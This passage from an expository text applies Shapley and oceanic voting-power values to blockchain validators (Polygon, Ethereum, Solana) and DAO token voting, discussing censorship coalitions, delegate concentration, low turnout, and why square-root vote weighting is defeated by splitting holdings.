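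The results at the two thresholds agree because a player's value is always the same at a quota of one third as at two thirds. This holds for any distribution of stake, although Motepalli and Jacobsen attribute the agreement to the unequal distribution. The correlation between power and stake is also expected, because none of the ten networks had a dominant validator, and in such networks power nearly equals weight. Power ratios near 1 do not show that a network is safe. On Polygon, four of the 105 validators together had enough stake to halt the network, and twelve had enough to rewrite the record.

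Ethereum has a larger leading player. According to Jiang, Yeo and Wen (2026), in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship*, the staking service Lido has 22.3% of the stake and Binance has 8.3%. With everyone else in the ocean, the game is interior at one third, one half and two thirds. Lido's value is therefore 0.283 at all three thresholds, a ratio of 1.27, and Binance's is 0.081. (These figures treat Lido as a single player, although it pools other people's coins.)

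Jiang and colleagues study a different danger, in which a coalition of validators ignores everyone else's blocks and shares the rewards. The validators join in random order, as in the Shapley value, but divide the rewards in proportion to stake. The coalition needs half the stake, and it may also need a minimum number of members, because excluding too many validators would attract attention and lower the currency's price.

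Under honest behaviour, a validator with 30% of the stake receives 30% of the rewards. If it faces an ocean of small validators and the attacking coalition closes as soon as it has half of the stake, the large validator can expect 37%. If the coalition must include 80% of the small validators, or of arrivals in general, the large validator is left out with probability 0.2. When it is included, its own stake enlarges the coalition, so it receives only $0.3/0.86$ of the rewards. Its expected share is $0.8 \times 0.349$, or 28%, which is less than it would get without the attack.

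Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with actual stakes. On Ethereum, which they modelled as 10,040 validators, the large validators lost as a group if the coalition needed more than about 5,800 members. On Solana, with 1,397 validators, the threshold was 425. They suggest that some concentration of stake may protect a network against this attack. The conclusion depends on uniform arrival, and they note that large validators might use bribes to join first. One way to study this would be to draw the large players' arrival times from a distribution that favours early times, as Hart's family of values allows.

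### Votes with tokens

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs on a blockchain, token holders vote on spending and software changes, usually with one vote per token. These votes have a quota and a result, so they fit the shareholder model more closely than mining does.

DAO votes also often lack an ocean of small voters, because many holders delegate their votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined 52 DAOs and found that the largest delegate had a median of 41.6% of the delegated votes. If all the other votes belonged to an ocean, such a delegate would have a value of 0.71. But the five largest delegates together had a median of 88.7%, and in the median DAO two delegates were enough for a majority. The first delegate's power then depends largely on the second and third, so calculating the value directly from the finite game is safer than using an oceanic formula.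 *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports similar concentration among votes actually cast, where voters who each had more than 5% of the total vote on a proposal held 76.2% of the voting power.

Most token holders neither vote nor delegate. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts typical participation at about 5% of circulating tokens. If only 5% of everyone else's tokens take part, a holder who always votes needs just 4.8% of all tokens for a majority of the votes cast, unless the rules require a minimum turnout. The correction for abstention, which doubled a 30% shareholder's value at 50% turnout, therefore matters far more in DAOs than in companies.

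Reformers have proposed giving large holders less than one vote per token, for example by counting the square root of a holding. This fails for the same reason as square-root sharing in pools, because holders gain votes by splitting their tokens among several names. A holder of 100 tokens has 10 votes under one name and 100 under a hundred names. *Concave is the New Linear* concludes that such splitting defeats these voting rules. Motepalli and Jacobsen propose square-root and logarithmic weights for validators, but their scheme works only if each additional identity is expensive, and they leave open how to ensure that.

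Delegation, staking and voter registration can also concentrate power by their design, as *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) argues. This concentration is difficult to measure. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), which studied three large DAOs, points out that one person or company can control several addresses, so an apparent ocean of small holders may include a major player.
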